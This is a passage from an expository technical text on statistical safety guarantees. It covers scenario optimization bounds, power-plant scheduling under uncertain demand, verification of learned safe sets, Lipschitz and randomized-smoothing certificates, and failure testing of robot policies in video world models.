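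The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If the operator samples from [0, 1] because past disturbances were all positive, the buffer will be about 0.98, which N exceeds on about 22 percent of the full interval from −1 to 1.

The percentage applies to one draw at a time. If a system meets 100 independent disturbances and each has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the buffer, the system has only a 0.6 percent chance of avoiding a violation.

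### When the samples also shape the design

The operator chose only one number. A designer who chooses many numbers can fit the design closely to the samples, so the guarantee needs more of them. For a convex problem with d decision variables, at most d scenarios determine the solution. The others could be removed without changing it. The condition on n becomes

Σ C(n, m) εᵐ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵐ ≤ β, summed over m from 0 to d − 1,

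where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With d = 1 this is the rule for the buffer. With d = 2, a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence needs 93 scenarios instead of 59.

In a nonconvex problem, the number of variables no longer limits the number of scenarios that matter. Suppose a robot must park as close as possible to a door at position 0, along a wall that runs only to the right of the door. It must stay at least 0.1 away from an obstacle whose position changes from day to day. On three recorded days the obstacle stood at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.38. The nearest spot free on all three days is 0.48.

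| Day removed | Nearest free spot |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| Obstacle at 0.05 | 0 |
| Obstacle at 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Obstacle at 0.38 | 0.3 |

Only the obstacle at 0.38 is close to the chosen spot, but removing any of the three days changes the solution. The value of a single decision variable therefore depends on three scenarios, and with more days it could depend on many more.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) deal with this by setting the guarantee after solving the problem. The designer finds a smaller list of scenarios that gives the same solution and from which no scenario can be dropped. The length k of this list then determines the bound. Garatti and Campi (2023) have since sharpened the result. In their version the violation probability is at most ε = 1 − t, where t solves

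(β/n) · Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(n, k) tⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over m from k to n − 1.

For small β this is almost the same as requiring that nε times the probability of exactly k violations in n draws equals β. With 500 scenarios and 95 percent confidence, the two theories give these limits on the share of new draws that violate the constraint:

| k | Convex problem with k variables | Nonconvex problem with k supporting scenarios |
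|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 12.3% | 14.5% |

The nonconvex bound is only moderately looser but harder to use. The theorem applies to the optimal solution, which a nonconvex solver may not find. Finding a short list usually means removing scenarios one at a time and solving the problem again each time. The designer also cannot know beforehand how many samples will be enough, because k could be as large as n, which would make the bound 100 percent.

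### Scheduling power plants for uncertain demand

In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) avoid all three difficulties for problems whose constraints have the form g(x) ≤ b(z), with the decision x on one side and the disturbance z on the other. The safety buffer for N has this form, and so does the problem of deciding which power plants to run each hour of the next day, where total output must be at least as large as demand.

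Suppose the scenarios are the hourly demands of past days. A schedule meets all of them if it meets the highest recorded demand in each of the 24 hours. A new day can then cause a shortfall only if its demand in some hour exceeds that hour's recorded peak. The chance of a shortfall is therefore at most the chance of a new peak, which does not depend on the schedule.

Finding the 24 peaks is a convex problem with 24 variables, so the convex bound applies with d = 24. The bound holds for every schedule that meets the peaks, even a suboptimal one from a solver that stopped early. The planner can often tighten it by counting how many different days the peaks came from. If all 24 came from ten days, the nonconvex formula applies with k = 10.

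Gallo and colleagues tested this on four generators, using weekday demand in mainland Spain from 2014 to 2024. The scheduling problem had 480 variables, 384 of them yes-or-no decisions. They solved it 12 times, each time using half the weekdays from three consecutive months, and used the other half to measure how often the schedule fell short. The confidence level was 1 − 10⁻⁶.

The general nonconvex method took an average of 4 hours and 33 minutes to compute its bound because it had to solve the scheduling problem repeatedly. Computing a bound by counting the days that supplied the peaks took 0.5 milliseconds. This faster bound was slightly looser in some months and the same in others. Both bounds were above the measured shortfall rate every time.

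To limit the shortfall probability to 10 percent, the formula that fixes the number of days of data in advance requires 533 days. A second procedure for the same limit collects days in batches and stops once few enough of them supply the peaks. In 100 runs, it never needed more than 376 days.

A 10 percent limit still allows a shortfall on one day in ten, which would be far too many without reserves. Lowering it to 1 percent at the same confidence would take about 5,500 weekdays of data, or 21 years, and demand would change over that time. The theory assumes days are independent draws from one distribution, which is why Gallo and colleagues used three-month windows. Their test days came from the same months as the scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how well the bound would hold in a later year. The model also ignores the limits of transmission lines.

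### Sampling from a learned safe set

Sampling can also check a safe set that a neural network has learned. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, studied three cars that move at constant speed and must avoid each other by steering. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, so the state has nine dimensions. The exact method for finding the states from which a collision is unavoidable computes values on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions.

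DeepReach trains a network to approximate these values instead. For each state, the network estimates how small the margin to a collision would get under good steering, and it also yields a steering rule. The candidate safe set contains every state whose estimated margin is above a chosen level. Because the estimate can be wrong, Lin and Bansal drew random states from the set, simulated the cars under the learned steering rule and counted collisions.

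If k of n samples collide, then with confidence 1 − β the share of colliding states in the set is at most ε, where

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer collisions when the true share is ε. When k = 0, it reduces to the rule that gave the 59 draws.

Lin and Bansal found 731 collisions in 3,684,118 samples, a rate of 0.020 percent. The true rate is at most 0.021 percent with 90 percent confidence, and at most 0.026 percent with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. An earlier version of the method, which accepted only sets with no collisions among the samples, certified a set with a volume of 0.56 and at most 0.001 percent unsafe states. The new version certified a volume of 0.81 with at most 0.026 percent unsafe states.

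The samples from the larger set include 731 unsafe states, so the robust constraint "no collision from any state in the set" is false for this controller. The probabilistic bound still holds, but it assumes random draws from the set, so whether it is good enough depends on how the cars reach these states. If the unsafe states lie near the set's boundary, cars that often drive close to the boundary will collide more than 0.026 percent of the time.

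The designer also has to choose the level that defines the set. Trying many levels on the same samples and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, because one may look good by luck. But the confidence in each bound is so high that, with 1,000 levels fixed in advance, the chance that any bound is wrong is still at most 10⁻¹³.

Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, which made its estimates more accurate where it had been too optimistic. With the limit set at 0.01 percent, the certified volume grew as follows:

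| System | Dimensions | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, the method behind the safety margins in the braking case, is a special case of the scenario approach. Both methods count how many past samples were worse than a threshold. The experiments include no disturbances during the motion, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

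### A known limit on the slope

A finite number of runs cannot bound the worst case by itself, because the model's output could spike at an untested input. A Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, limits the size of such spikes.

For N the constant is 3, its steepest slope. Running N at 21 points from −1 to 1, spaced 0.1 apart, gives a largest value of 1.5. Every z in the interval lies within 0.05 of one of these points, so

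N(z) ≤ 1.5 + 3 · 0.05 = 1.65.

Unlike the buffer from 59 random draws, 1.65 is a sound upper bound. An evenly spaced grid also wastes runs where the model's output is low. A run at z shows that N stays at or below 1.65 within a distance of (1.65 − N(z))/3, so four well-chosen runs prove the same bound:

| Run at z | N(z) | Distance covered | Part of the interval covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −1 to −0.62 |
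| −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.12 | −0.72 to −0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.38 to 1 |

The number of runs in a grid grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. In six dimensions, a grid with 21 points per coordinate has 21⁶ = 85,766,121 points. At 0.7 seconds per run that takes almost two years, and the photonic device's 100 coordinates would need about 10¹³² runs. Choosing the points cleverly saves runs where the harm is low, but near the maximum the runs still have to be close together in every direction. The bound also depends on the distance used to define L. With Euclidean distance, an input can be up to 0.05 · √6 = 0.12 from the nearest grid point, and the bound rises from 1.65 to 1.87.

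For a ReLU network with known weights, multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adding the results gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For N this gives 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, three times the true constant, and the bound from 21 runs rises to 1.95. The overestimate tends to grow with every layer. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, note that Lipschitz methods usually need access to the model's parameters and scale poorly to deep networks.

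A closed simulator gives no such access. If a simulated gripper either holds an object or drops it, the output jumps and no finite L exists. An engineer could estimate L from past runs, but as with the camera, the estimate may be too low.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing needs neither the weights nor a Lipschitz constant. It replaces the model f by its average over noisy copies of the input:

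g(x) = average of f(x + e),

where each component of e is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Even if f jumps, g changes gradually, because a small shift of x moves the cloud of noisy inputs only slightly and the old and new clouds mostly overlap.

How much g can change follows from the variance C of f under the noise. Let w be the probability density of a noisy input after a shift by δ, divided by its density before the shift. Then

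g(x + δ) − g(x) = average of (f − g(x)) · (w − 1),

where the average runs over the original cloud. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of C times the average of (w − 1)². For normal noise, the average of (w − 1)² is e^(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1. Setting the result equal to a tolerance τ and solving for the length of δ gives the radius

R = σ√(ln(1 + τ²/C)).

No shift shorter than R can change g by more than τ. Zhang and Frank show that this is the largest radius the variance alone allows. They then add the length G of the gradient of g, which sampling can estimate too. The largest change within a distance R becomes

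√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G,

and a bisection finds the largest R for which this stays within the tolerance.

For example, let f(z) = 0.4z, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. The variance is 0.04, and the first formula gives R = 0.42. With the gradient of 0.4, the first term of the second formula vanishes and R = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which is exact.

Zhang and Frank tested the method on a network that estimates how far someone has rotated a handwritten digit. The tolerance was 10 degrees. A third version of their method also uses the average of f and the known range of its outputs. They compared it with α-smoothing, an earlier method that uses only the share of noisy predictions falling inside an accepted range. A second test used a pretrained network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of six years. Each test had 100 images and a confidence level of 90 percent:

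| Task | Method | Average certified radius | Images with no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation | α-smoothing | 0.120 | 6 |
| Digit rotation | Zhang and Frank | 0.210 | 0 |
| Age | α-smoothing | 0.817 | 59 |
| Age | Zhang and Frank | 2.152 | not reported |

The radius is the Euclidean length of the change to the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.210, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, shifts each pixel by about two levels out of 255. For the photographs, a change of length 2.152 shifts each pixel by about five levels. These changes are small, though the age network is a large pretrained model that Zhang and Frank used unmodified.

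The certificates are also less certain than their confidence level suggests. The variance and gradient are estimated from samples, and the intervals around them assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which holds only approximately for a finite sample. Zhang and Frank checked 100 digit certificates with projected gradient descent. For two of them, the search found a change inside the certified radius that moved the prediction by more than 10 degrees. In the worse case, that change was less than half the certified radius. Two errors in 100 are within the rate that the confidence level allows. For most of the others, the search found changes that moved the prediction this much only at two to five times the certified radius.

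A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers the smoothed function g, not f. Smoothing N with σ = 0.25 lowers its maximum on [−1, 1] from 1.5 to about 1.02, because the noise averages the narrow peak at −0.5 with the lower values around it. A buffer of 1.1 is therefore safe for the smoothed model at every z in the interval, but N exceeds 1.1 on a sixth of the interval.

The method therefore suits parts of a system that engineers can run in averaged form. A car could estimate its distance to an obstacle by averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of each camera image, and the certificate would then apply to the estimate the brakes use. But a grid or a robot meets a single disturbance, so a certificate for the average of a world model does not bound the harm from that disturbance.

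### Testing robots in generated video

Large video models can predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. Researchers can run a policy inside such a model, count the failures and apply the formulas above to bound the failure rate in generated video. If the model's probability for every event were within η of the true probability, the real failure rate would exceed the model's by at most η. No known method measures η for video, so evidence of a model's accuracy comes from comparing specific predictions with reality.

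*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) describes a test in which a video model generated the outcomes of a policy's actions and a vision-language model scored them. The scores were too low for actions like those in the training data and too high for unfamiliar ones. Such errors are dangerous because a policy can exploit them, as also happens in offline reinforcement learning. The video model reproduced the robot arm's movements accurately but had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects.

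*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses test cases built from incident reports and safety manuals, and finds that video models often downplay or leave out the severe consequences of hazardous actions. Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. If a model never shows a pan catching fire, the counting formula will return a tiny failure rate with high confidence after a million generated videos.

Some predictions do carry over to real robots. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses generative image editing to change a scene's lighting, object positions and other features, then predicts from the edited images how much a policy's success rate will drop. It tested these predictions in more than 500 trials on real hardware, covering two policies and twelve kinds of change. The predicted and real success rates differed by 0.1 on average for one policy and by 0.19 for the other.

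If the trials were spread evenly, each policy had about 20 trials for each kind of change. A success rate measured in 20 trials can easily be off by 0.1 by chance, so the gap for the better-predicted policy may be mostly noise. The predictions are useful for deciding which conditions to test or collect data in first, but with gaps of this size they can't establish that a failure is rare.

Akinwande and colleagues, who verified the braking system, cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that failures found in world models transfer to the real world. That paper uses a world model to detect failures while a robot is working. It doesn't test transfer, because nobody sampled failures in the model and then reproduced them on the robot.

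A technician remotely controls the robot, which has two arms and handles cables in a data center. Ward and colleagues trained a small model, with about 570,000 trainable parameters, on recordings of 83 successful runs. The model uses images compressed by Cosmos Tokenizer, a large pretrained video encoder from NVIDIA. At each moment it predicts what will happen next and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The monitor raises an alarm if the uncertainty rises above a threshold, which Ward and colleagues set from successful runs that were not in the training data.

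The monitor was tested on seven successful runs and nine failures, mostly dropped cables, and the calibration was repeated 32 times with different splits of the successful runs. On average, the monitor caught 95 percent of the failures and correctly passed 88 percent of the successful runs. In the recording analyzed in detail, the uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable.

The threshold comes with a conformal guarantee, but only against false alarms, because the calibration uses no failures. The monitor misses failures during which the model's confidence stays high, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often that happens. Nine failures are also too few to set a tight limit by counting. Even if the monitor had caught all nine, the rule behind the 59 draws would show only that it misses at most 28 percent of similar failures, at 95 percent confidence.
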